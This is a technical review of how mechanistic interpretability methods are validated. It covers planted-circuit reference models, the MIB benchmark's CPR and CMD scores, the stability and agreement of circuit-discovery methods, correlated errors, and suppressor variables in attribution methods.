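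The datasets are good at exposing methods that highlight suppressors, which are features that improve a classifier's predictions but have no statistical relation to the class. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second pixel from the first, so the second gets a large weight. The PTB's answer key marks suppressors as unimportant, but many popular methods highlight them. In the PTB's studies, these methods often did little or no better than random baselines and sometimes did worse than simple edge detection.

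Whether that is a failure depends on what the method is meant to show. The classifier uses the second pixel, so a method meant to show what the model uses should highlight it. The PTB's measurand is closer to which features are informative about the class.

A model may also use only part of a shape, such as one block of the T, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. One of their scores allows for this by measuring the share of the total attribution that falls on the relevant pixels. A method can get full marks on this score without highlighting pixels that the model ignores.

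### What a certificate would need

A certified reference material comes with an assigned value and its uncertainty. Its producer must also show that the bottles are alike (homogeneity) and that the contents won't change in storage (stability). For some uses, especially in medicine, the producer should check commutability, which means that results from different methods relate to one another on the material as they do on ordinary samples. Nobody appears to have put a reference model through all of this, but published results allow a rough assessment.

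The assigned value of an InterpBench model is a list of edges with no stated uncertainty. The best available substitute for that uncertainty is the measured effect of components outside the circuit. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's activity with its activity on another input, no outside component in the 16 main models changed the output on more than 9% of inputs, and most never changed it. But under zero ablation, which sets a component's activity to zero, the median outside component in one model changed the output on 75% of inputs.

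Zero ablation is widely regarded as unreliable, but mean ablation also causes errors when it is applied to everything outside the circuit at once. Under this test, the planted circuits gave the right answer on 63% to 100% of inputs, depending on the task, in the 14 classification tasks. In the two tasks with numerical outputs, they came within the allowed 0.05 of the right answer on 0% and 53% of inputs. A true circuit can thus fail a faithfulness test. A certificate would have to state the ablation for which its edge list is valid, just as a certified length for a steel rod has to include the temperature at which it holds.

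The later models partly address this. Their training swaps about half of the unmatched components at once, which discourages those components from acting as backups for one another. The labels are also coarse. In the model for indirect object identification, each step of the planted circuit occupies a whole layer, so the design doesn't determine which of the layer's heads carries out that step.

Copies of a model file are identical, but networks trained from different random seeds vary, much like separate production batches. In a test with ten seeds on seven tasks, the share of swaps that gave the expected output hardly changed on some tasks and varied by several percentage points on others. InterpBench generally provides one network per program, so a method's score might depend on a quirk of that network. Training networks from several seeds for each circuit would show how much the score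 depends on such quirks.

The PTB datasets have a similar gap. Clark and colleagues report that explanations vary between architectures that perform equally well, so laboratories in a comparison would have to use the same trained network as well as the same images.

A model's weights stay the same over time, but the software that reads them changes. Gupta and colleagues gave their code and models permanent identifiers, which helps, but they store the edge labels and model settings in Python's pickle format, which can stop loading properly after a library update. A new version of the software could also divide a model into edges differently, so that the old labels no longer fit. Tan and colleagues reloaded each of their new models from its saved file and tested it on fresh inputs. Repeating that test after every software update would be an easy way to check stability.

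### The MIB benchmark and its two scores

Commutability is harder to assess, because it requires results from the same methods on both models with planted mechanisms and ordinary models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides some of these results. Its Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers four ordinary language models and one InterpBench-style model with a planted circuit for indirect object identification. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later shared task that used the benchmark.

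For the ordinary models, the benchmark starts from the same normalised faithfulness score, $f$, that Seth and colleagues use. The score is 0 for a circuit that recovers none of the behaviour and 1 for a circuit that matches the full model.

To avoid depending on one cut-off, Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for circuits $C_k$ of ten sizes, where $k$ is the share of edges kept, from 0.1% to 100%. They then estimate two areas:

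$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, and it favours methods that find the components that help the model do the task. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. The two can conflict because a circuit that omits components working against the right answer can have an $f$ above 1. If $f$ were 1.4 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.4, higher than the full model's score of 1, but CMD would be 0.4.

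Both scores give small circuits very little weight. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing when they contain up to 2% of the edges, but match the model perfectly when they contain 5% or more. The method's CMD would be only 0.03, as good as most of the best results on gpt2-small. Researchers usually want circuits with a few per cent of the edges or fewer, so a method can have a low CMD and still fail at the sizes they care about.

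A good CMD also doesn't imply that a method has found the right edges. Tan and colleagues tested EAP and an edge-masking version of Subnetwork Probing on circuits they had planted. The two methods identified the planted edges about equally well, with average precisions of 0.49 and 0.51, but had CMDs of 0.17 and 0.05. This is good evidence that behaviour alone can't validate a circuit.

### A commutability check

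Mueller and colleagues published these results for indirect object identification:

| Method | Ablation used to find the circuit | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | gpt2-small: CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | Counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP | Mean | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP | Optimal (a learned constant) | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | Counterfactual | 0.74 | 0.03 |
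| EAP | Counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | None | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Neuron patching with integrated gradients | Counterfactual | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random scores | None | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Neuron attribution patching | Counterfactual | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact edge patching | Counterfactual | 0.28 | 0.02 |

EAP with mean ablation scores higher than EAP-IG-inputs on the planted circuit (0.78 versus 0.71). The order reverses on gpt2-small, where EAP with mean ablation has a distance of 0.29 from the full model and EAP-IG-inputs has a distance of 0.03 (lower is better). Taken at face value, these results mean the planted model isn't commutable, and anyone who used it to choose between these two methods would pick the one that does much worse on gpt2-small.

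But the comparison is confounded by the type of ablation. To calculate CMD, Mueller and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with activity from counterfactual prompts. EAP-IG had used the same kind of ablation to find its circuit, whereas EAP had used mean ablation. AUROC only compares edge scores with the planted edges, so it doesn't put EAP at this disadvantage. When EAP also uses counterfactual ablation, the reversal disappears. Its AUROC is 0.73 and its CMD is 0.03, against 0.71 and 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs.

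The rest of the table shows a similar pattern, with one large exception. Excluding the random scores, the rankings on the two models have a Spearman correlation of −0.03. Among the seven methods that use counterfactual ablation, the correlation is 0.08, but it rises to 0.85 when exact edge patching is excluded.

Exact patching has the best CMD on gpt2-small but the worst AUROC on the planted circuit, 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may perform poorly because they ran this slow method on fewer prompts, and because the effects of removing single edges may not predict the effect of removing many together. Neither explanation easily accounts for a score this low, since a random ranking should score about 0.5. Something systematic, such as the treatment of signs or an oddity of this model, seems to lower the ranking of the planted edges.

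With only one planted model, small differences between methods are also weak evidence that one is better. Random scoring gave 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so a gap of 0.07 could be noise.

The columns also contain different scores, and a fairer check would use the same score on both kinds of model. Tan and colleagues report an average CMD (lower is better) of 0.17 for EAP and 0.05 for EAP-IG on their 16 planted test pairs. In MIB's results for indirect object identification, EAP-IG-inputs also does better than counterfactual EAP on Qwen-2.5 (0.02 against 0.15) and Gemma-2 (0.04 against 0.06), and equals it on gpt2-small and Llama-3.1. The order carries over, but two methods are too few to establish commutability.

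Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC with many thresholds on compiled, InterpBench-style and ordinarily trained networks for the same tasks, and recorded how accurate the resulting circuits were. Averaged over five tasks, the results for ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for the InterpBench-style networks and 0.57 with those for the compiled ones. This supports InterpBench's realism, but it can't show commutability, which concerns the relation between methods, because the test used only ACDC.

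They also found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap worked. That could put EAP and Subnetwork Probing at a disadvantage to ACDC, which doesn't rely on gradients as they do. Reference materials often fail commutability in this way, when manufacturing leaves something behind that affects one method more than another.

A deeper difficulty is that natural models differ from one another. For the same task, exact patching has a CMD of 0.02 on gpt2-small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. If the relation between methods changes this much between ordinary models, no single reference model can represent them all. Producers of a reference model would need to state which models it is meant to represent.

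### The single-answer objection

InterpBench's training penalises every mechanism except the planted one, so each model has one correct circuit by design. Tests on these models therefore can't show how a method behaves when several circuits are correct. Natural models may have several, as the rival circuits in gpt2-small suggest, and Tan and colleagues say they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

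Planted circuits also stand out far more clearly than hand-found ones. In InterpBench's model for indirect object identification, swapping a component of the circuit changes the answer on 48% to 100% of inputs, while swapping one outside it almost never does. In gpt2-small, swapping a component of the hand-found circuit changes the answer on 2.8% of inputs on average, compared with 0.9% for other components. These averages exclude the first MLP layer, which isn't in the hand-found circuit but changes nearly every answer when swapped.

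Defenders of planted circuits reply that they serve as a minimum test. According to Gupta and colleagues, a method that can't recover an accurate circuit in these small models won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art one. They call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, but its signal is so clear that it is closer to a best case. Failing the test should therefore count heavily against a method, even though passing it proves little.

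The reply is sound if the planted model is easier in every way that matters to the method. That can't be assumed, because exact patching fails on MIB's planted circuit and does best on gpt2-small. A failure is more convincing if it recurs on models made in different ways, such as with Tracr and with InterpBench's training, and if researchers have ruled out artefacts such as small gradients.

Producers could also plant two redundant circuits in one network and accept either as correct. A method that returned half of each would fail. Such a network would test methods in the situation where critics say a single answer key is misleading. Producers would have to change the training, which currently discourages backup circuits.

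## How much circuit discovery methods agree, and how much of the difference is noise

If methods disagree only because of noise, two methods' results should differ about as much as one method's results differ between two samples of prompts. A larger difference would suggest that the methods measure different things or that at least one is biased. Testing this requires measuring both differences on the same models and tasks, and most studies report only one.

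### Two methods on six tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP). RelP uses the same kind of formula as EAP-IG but alters the backward pass that produces the gradient, for example by treating each attention pattern as fixed.

They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and two sets of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of components. A component entered the task's circuit if it was kept for at least half of the prompts. They did this once for attention heads and MLP layers, and again for the individual neurons inside the MLP layers.

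| What changes | Average overlap, heads and layers | Average overlap, neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The method, on the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| The task, with EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.12 or less |
| The task, with RelP | about 0.38 | 0.12 or less |

The two methods' scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

The first column would be alarming in a laboratory, because it would mean that the choice of procedure affected the result more than the choice of sample. It would be as if two procedures each listed the main pollutants in several rivers, and one procedure's lists for two different rivers were more alike than the two procedures' lists for the same river. The second column is less worrying, because changing the task alters a neuron circuit at least as much as changing the method does.

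Much of the 0.56 comes from the two Gemma models. Each has 26 MLP layers and 208 attention heads, and EAP-IG fills its circuits of about 24 components almost entirely with MLP layers. Two random choices of 24 layers out of 26 would overlap by 0.86 on average, so its circuits for different tasks are almost bound to be similar. Li and Subramani's component counts imply that EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlap by about 0.8 in the Gemma models but only about 0.4 in the other three. In the two Llama models, circuits from different methods overlap by 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the task. Outside Gemma, changing the method therefore seems to change the circuit about as much as changing the task does.

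The methods also tend to select different kinds of component, which limits their agreement. For indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuit has one attention head and 21 MLP layers, while RelP's has 17 heads and four MLP layers. These counts alone limit the overlap between the two circuits to at most 0.13.

Still, counting alone doesn't explain the similarity between tasks. When Li and Subramani ablated EAP-IG's component circuit for a task, the model lost only 0.7 percentage points more accuracy than when they ablated another task's circuit. With neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. EAP-IG's component circuits therefore contain parts that nearly every task needs.

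Why the methods disagree is less clear. Both are meant to approximate patching, so a difference in purpose can't explain all of the gap. But RelP takes its gradient at the corrupt prompt, which corresponds to restoring a clean activation in a corrupt run, while EAP-IG averages gradients at points between the clean and corrupt prompts. The experiment also used one fixed set of 1,000 prompts per task, so we can't estimate from it how much each method's circuit would change on a new set.

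### Variation between single prompts

Méloux and colleagues supply part of that missing estimate. In gpt2-small, they found that the standard deviation of an edge's exact patching score across prompts was typically about half the mean score. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP's scores varied less in absolute terms, but their means were smaller by a larger factor.

Their conclusion that the signal is too weak to identify stable circuits reliably from a finite sample is too pessimistic for average scores. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%. Edges with average scores far above the cut-off would then stay in the circuit, and most of the instability would come from edges near the cut-off.

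Some of the variation between prompts is also real. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. For indirect object identification, 256 features appeared in at least half of the single-prompt circuits, yet ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. When they instead ablated each prompt's own top features, the correct name became far less probable. They infer that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

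*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that single-prompt circuits for subject–verb agreement in gpt2-small fell into two groups according to their prompt templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. More prompts would make the average over both groups more precise, but that average might not describe how the model handles either group of prompts.

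### Resampling the data

Méloux and colleagues next measured how much whole circuits changed. They used EAP-IG on three tasks (indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and the year task) in gpt2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561 across bootstrap resamples, 0.790 across newly generated datasets, and 0.799 across paraphrased prompts.

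These averages cover different sets of tasks. The paraphrase average leaves out subject–verb agreement, and the other two include one combination of model and task whose circuit has a single edge and so always overlaps perfectly with itself. On the five combinations that had all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Resampling old data changes a circuit more than generating new data does, which is odd because bootstrap samples should, in theory, vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise, but the datasets probably differed too. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits had an average error of 0.66 under the bootstrap and only 0.15 on the new datasets. Until we can explain the difference, we can't treat the circuit overlap from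 either the bootstrap or the new datasets as the noise level for EAP-IG.

Better estimation can remove some of the noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a variant of EAP-IG called CEAP. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every point along the path equal weight, while CEAP weights each one by how far the activation moves in that step:

$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

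Here $a_k$ is the activation after $k$ of the $K$ steps, and $g_k$ is the gradient there. Suppose an activation moves from 0 to 0.2 in the first step and to 2 in the second, with gradients of 3 and 1. EAP-IG gives 2 × (3 + 1)/2 = 4, while CEAP gives 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8 = 2.4. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

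### Changing the settings or the estimator

Méloux and colleagues also ran seven configurations of the EAP family on the same data and compared each circuit with a median circuit. In five combinations of model and task, this median circuit is identical to the one that EAP-IG finds with its usual settings. One of the five, verb agreement in gpt2-small, is uninformative because its circuit is a single edge. The other four allow a direct comparison between noise and method:

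| Model and task | Bootstrap resample | New dataset | Another setting of EAP-IG | Another estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.78–1.00 | 0.04–0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.39–0.71 | 0.02–0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81–0.96 | 0.53–0.58 |

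The settings are the way of combining scores and the kind of ablation. The other estimators are EAP, the version of EAP-IG that interpolates between activations, and a shortcut that averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupt inputs. All 12 changes of estimator gave lower overlap than the average pair of new datasets, and ten of them also gave lower overlap than the average pair of bootstrap resamples. Because the estimators used the same prompts, sampling noise can't explain these differences.

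This is the most direct evidence that disagreement between methods exceeds the noise within a single method, but it has two weaknesses. The Llama circuits reproduce the model's behavior poorly, changing its answer on 59% to 80% of prompts, so only the gpt2-small row compares circuits that mostly work. Differences in size also lower the overlap. The overlap of 0.02 is between a circuit of seven edges and a circuit of 448 that contains all seven.

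Settings can matter much more on other tasks. The study's often-cited lowest overlap, 0.071, comes from indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where the shortcut's nine-edge circuit and the six-edge median circuit share one edge. On the same task, switching only EAP-IG's scoring from a sum to a median left two shared edges out of 11. On verb agreement, the same switch gave an overlap of 0.84. But every configuration's circuit for indirect object identification had an error of at least 0.69, so the low overlaps on that task are between circuits that don't explain the behaviour.

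The disagreement is also confined to a small part of the model. Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once for the year task in gpt2-small and got 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and about half of those edges appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits.

### Six algorithms on one task

The EAP variants are closely related, so comparing them may understate how far methods can differ. Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs ran a more varied set of algorithms from their CircuitKIT library on indirect object identification in gpt2-small. The scores below are the share of the behaviour each circuit recovers under two kinds of ablation. The last column shows how many of the 15 attention heads from the original hand analysis appear among each method's top 15 components.

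| Method | Patching | Zero ablation | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that adapts its path to the model instead of following a straight line. The three EAP methods find similar numbers of known heads, but CD-T finds none, even though it is faithful on both tests. CD-T's list is mostly MLP layers, while EAP's has 14 heads and one MLP layer, so the two lists can't overlap by more than 0.15.

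That gap looks too large to be noise, although Seth and colleagues ran each algorithm only once for this comparison. CD-T doesn't use corrupt prompts, so it can't be estimating the same patching effect as EAP, which fits the view that the methods measure different things. ACDC's poor result is weaker evidence about the method, because the comparison fixed the number of components in its circuit, which normally varies.

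### Why the stability figures differ

Seth and colleagues also resampled the data for EAP-IG on two tasks in each of six models. The average overlap was between 0.80 and 0.92 in all 12 cases, well above the 0.561 from Méloux and colleagues. Much of this gap disappears after a correction for chance. The circuits from Seth and colleagues keep 70% of the heads and layers, and random circuits of that size would already overlap by 0.54. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1, the range of 0.80 to 0.92 becomes 0.57 to 0.83. The circuits from Méloux and colleagues keep under 0.1% of the edges, so chance overlap is close to zero and their figure stays at 0.56. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the rescaling doesn't remove every effect of circuit size.

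*Circuit Condensation* (2026), a paper on training that concentrates a behaviour in a smaller circuit, compares the overlap between circuits from different random seeds with the overlap expected by chance. The overlap was higher for completing Python documentation (0.76) than for indirect object identification (0.53), but lower relative to chance (45 times chance, compared with 205 times). For indirect object identification, the larger circuit contained 93% of the smaller one, so much of the apparent mismatch was a difference in size.

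Measured agreement also depends on the units compared. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two resamples of the data for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, had an overlap of 0.58 for edges and 0.62 for nodes. For a second behaviour, the overlaps were 0.77 and 0.86. The steering vectors built from these circuits, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97.

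The choice of units matters even more when comparing single prompts. Using EAP-IG, Li and Subramani found that the task circuit typically covered 89% of a single prompt's circuit when the units were heads and layers, but only 4% when they were neurons.

Overlap "across seeds" can mean different things, depending on what the seed changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.97 over 40 seeds for circuits in image classifiers. Those seeds changed the 1,000 random masks that the method uses, apparently with the same images each time. The result shows that a method's own randomness can have little effect on the circuit it finds, but it isn't comparable with the overlap between circuits found on different samples of data.

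Because of these differences, no single pass mark works for all circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, but only the single-edge circuit passes in their own bootstrap results. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 0.75, while two random circuits that each keep 90% of a model's components would pass.

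### A crossed study of settings

Mahale's preregistered study comes closest to the crossed design needed to estimate variance components. It varied seven choices in discovering circuits for indirect object identification in gpt2-small, including the ablation, the corruption, the evaluation metric and the random seed that selects the prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.14 on average, about 45 times the chance level for circuits of the median size, but the median overlap was 0.04.

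Differences in circuit size account for part of this. About a third of the circuits had ten edges, and slightly more than a third had 5,000 or 10,000. A ten-edge circuit can overlap with a 5,000-edge one by at most 0.002, and such mismatched pairs make up nearly a quarter of all pairs.

Mahale estimated variance components for the logarithm of circuit size, not for the circuits' contents. The interaction between ablation and corruption accounted for 79% of the variance, while ablation alone and the size threshold accounted for 4% each. Everything else accounted for about 12%, which limits how much of the variation in size could come from the choice of prompts.

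The pattern was different for the short written claims that Mahale derived from the circuits. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered the share of pairs with different claims from 73% to 59%, but fixing the seed, and therefore the prompts, lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points. Using the same prompts therefore does almost nothing to help analysts who choose different settings reach the same claims. The result doesn't show how much the claims would vary if only the prompts changed.

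### Sources of variance

The table shows which sources of variation the four broadest studies measured. A "yes" for task means the study compared circuits for different tasks with one another.

| Source | Li and Subramani | Méloux and colleagues | Seth and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (single prompts) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Resample (new set of prompts) | no | yes, EAP-IG only | yes, EAP-IG only | yes |
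| Setting | circuit size only | yes | no | yes |
| Method | yes | EAP family only | yes | EAP family only |
| Task | yes | no | no | no |
| Team | no | no | no | no |

None of these studies measured all of the first five sources together. Most importantly, none varied resample, method and task together. Li and Subramani varied the method and the task but didn't resample, while Méloux and colleagues resampled only with EAP-IG and didn't compare circuits across tasks. We therefore don't know what share of the disagreement between unrelated methods is noise, or whether that share changes from task to task.

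No published figure isolates how much circuits differ because different teams found them. Seth et al. and Méloux et al. both resampled EAP-IG circuits for indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, and got average overlaps of 0.83 and 0.39 respectively. But their circuits differ so much in units and size that we can't use the gap to estimate how much two teams would differ if they followed the same instructions.

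## Whether agreement between methods is evidence of correctness

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence of correctness when their errors are less correlated. If five methods put the same edge in a circuit, they may provide five pieces of evidence or barely more than one. On the measurement-error view, agreement should count for a lot because the errors of different methods tend to cancel out. Supporters of reference models reply that methods can share an error and so agree on a wrong answer.

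### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose $n$ methods score the same edges in the same units, and $e_i$ is the gap between method $i$'s score and the true value. Each method's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two methods have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\right) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

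With five methods and $r$ = 0, the variance of the average is 0.2$\sigma^2$, so its typical error is 45% of a single method's. With $r$ = 0.8, the variance is 0.84$\sigma^2$ and the typical error is still 92% of a single method's, which makes the five methods equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Even a thousand such methods would be equivalent to only 1.25, because the variance can't fall below 0.8$\sigma^2$.

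Correlated errors also make the average look more reliable than it is. The expected variance between the methods' scores is $(1-r)\sigma^2$, which is 0.2$\sigma^2$ when $r$ = 0.8. An analyst who divides this by five, the number of methods, to get the variance of the average would report 0.04$\sigma^2$ instead of 0.84$\sigma^2$. The reported standard uncertainty would be too small by a factor of 4.6.

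### Estimating the correlation

Gradient-based methods are likely to have a high $r$, because many of them are nearly the same calculation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that DeepLIFT and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are identical to gradient × input in certain simple networks. EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG all multiply the same difference in activation by some form of the gradient, and researchers often run all three from one code library. A bug in the library or a poor choice of corrupt prompts would affect all three.

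Researchers can measure $r$ on a reference model. Suppose the model has 1,000 edges outside the planted circuit, and two methods each wrongly include 50 of them. If their errors were independent, they would share two or three false edges. If they share 40, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.040 - 0.05^2}{0.05 \times 0.95} = 0.79$$

A second method adds almost nothing when it shares most of the first method's false edges. Suppose each method finds 90% of the planted edges and wrongly includes 50 of the 1,000 edges that don't belong. When one method includes an edge, the odds that the edge belongs rise by a factor of 18 (0.9/0.05). When two independent methods both include it, the odds rise by a factor of 324. If the methods share 40 of their 50 false edges, the factor is only about 20 (0.81/0.04).

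Researchers should calculate the error correlation $r$ separately for edges inside the circuit. Otherwise, two methods that each miss many planted edges would seem to have correlated errors even if they missed different ones. Latent class models likewise assume that methods' errors are independent conditional on whether an edge is in the circuit.

Suitable data already exist. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes an experiment with four discovery methods on fourteen tasks with reference circuits, many of them from InterpBench. Each method ran with 30 random seeds per task, and all four received the same 100 prompts for a given seed. If two methods were compared on the same seed, the correlation between their errors would include errors caused by the shared prompts, so comparing them on different seeds would leave only the errors that come from the methods themselves. An estimate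 from small networks with planted circuits may not hold for ordinary language models, however.

### Combining circuit methods

The best evidence that combining methods helps comes from the 2025 shared task based on the MIB benchmark. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried three combinations. One averaged the edge scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Another used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning. The third averaged all four sets of scores. The table gives their CPR on the private test prompts (higher is better):

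| Method | gpt2-small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) alone | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Average of three EAP methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Edge Pruning, started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

Averaging the three related methods produced no overall gain. It helped on indirect object identification in both models but hurt on multiple choice, where the private test has only 50 questions. Adding Edge Pruning to the average raised the score from 1.59 to 1.83, which is also better than Edge Pruning alone. This is what the formula predicts if Edge Pruning's errors are less correlated with those of the EAP family. The methods still aren't independent, because Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG's scores and, for Qwen, took its signs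 from them.

Mondorf and colleagues found that taking a plain average of the methods' scores for each edge worked better than requiring all the methods to agree. They tested the stricter rule by giving each edge its lowest score from any method, which amounts to keeping only the edges that every method selects.

Another approach is to look for agreement between repeated runs of one method. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, ran EAP-IG on bootstrap resamples of the prompts and dropped edges whose scores changed sign. This works much like a significance test, because an edge whose average score is only one standard error above zero will have a negative score in about 16% of resamples.

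Arad and colleagues report results for this filter combined with two other changes to how edges enter the circuit. The combination raised CPR for seven of nine model-task pairs, for example from 2.08 to 2.39 on indirect object identification in Llama-3.1. But for gpt2-small and Qwen-2.5, their baseline scores match the ones Mondorf and colleagues list for the public test prompts. The combination scored 1.89, 1.71 and 1.04 on those two models, while the private-test baselines from Mondorf and colleagues are 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15, so the gain disappears.

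*CIRCUS* (2026) applies the same idea to pruning settings, keeping only the edges that survive 25 ways of pruning one scored graph. This strict consensus came within 2% of the best single setting on every prompt. Filters like these can remove edges that depend on a particular sample or setting, but not errors in the underlying scores, because every run shares them.

### Better scores and wrong circuits

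All of these gains are in circuit performance, which isn't the same as finding the right edges. A CPR of 2.43 means the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. CMD, which measures distance from the full model's behaviour, averaged 0.03 both for EAP-IG alone and for the combination of all four methods. The two scores can differ this much because the benchmark ranks edges differently for each and so evaluates different circuits. Mondorf and colleagues also chose Edge Pruning's settings to do well on a combination of the two scores.

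Selecting circuits by faithfulness can favour the wrong one and discard a better one that the method has already found. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compares circuits of the same size that the same method found on different seeds, and reports cases where the more faithful circuit matched the reference less closely. On a task about completing Python documentation, the reference circuit matched the full model's answers only 34% of the time, and several methods found circuits that scored higher.

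### Suppressor variables

Attribution methods can agree in assigning importance to a feature that contains no information about the answer, such as the suppressors in the PTB's image datasets. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives exactly how much importance popular methods give suppressors.

Their example has two features. The first is the answer (+1 or −1) plus noise, and the second is only noise. The noise terms have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier uses the second feature to cancel some of the noise in the first, so its weights are

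$$w_1 = \alpha \qquad w_2 = -\alpha c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ scales the weights to unit length. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give:

| Method | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Permutation importance (shuffle a feature and measure the added error) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping (remove a feature and measure the added error) | 1.02 | 0.25 |
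| Pattern (covariance of a feature with the model's output) | above 0 | 0 |

The gradient gives the suppressor slightly more weight than the informative feature. LIME's scores are roughly proportional to the same weights, and the standard version of SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's value. A user who runs all three methods on this model learns little more than from the gradient alone. Pixel flipping, a common faithfulness test, wouldn't expose the problem either, because it also assigns importance to the suppressor.

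The methods correctly show what the model uses, but users often want to know which features are related to the answer. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) treats these as separate questions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model adjusts for age, and an attribution method may highlight age as a result. A doctor who concludes that age is a risk factor would be wrong, even if many methods agree.

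The pattern method gives the suppressor zero because it uses the statistics of the data as well as the model's weights. Wilming and colleagues found three other methods that do the same. In this example, the user learns more from a disagreement between one of these methods and the gradient than from agreement between the gradient and LIME.

### Randomised networks

Methods can also agree because they all respond to the input or to the network's architecture, neither of which depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2018 by replacing an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The plain gradient changed, but guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same picture however many layers they randomised. Its pictures also resembled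 the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no network.

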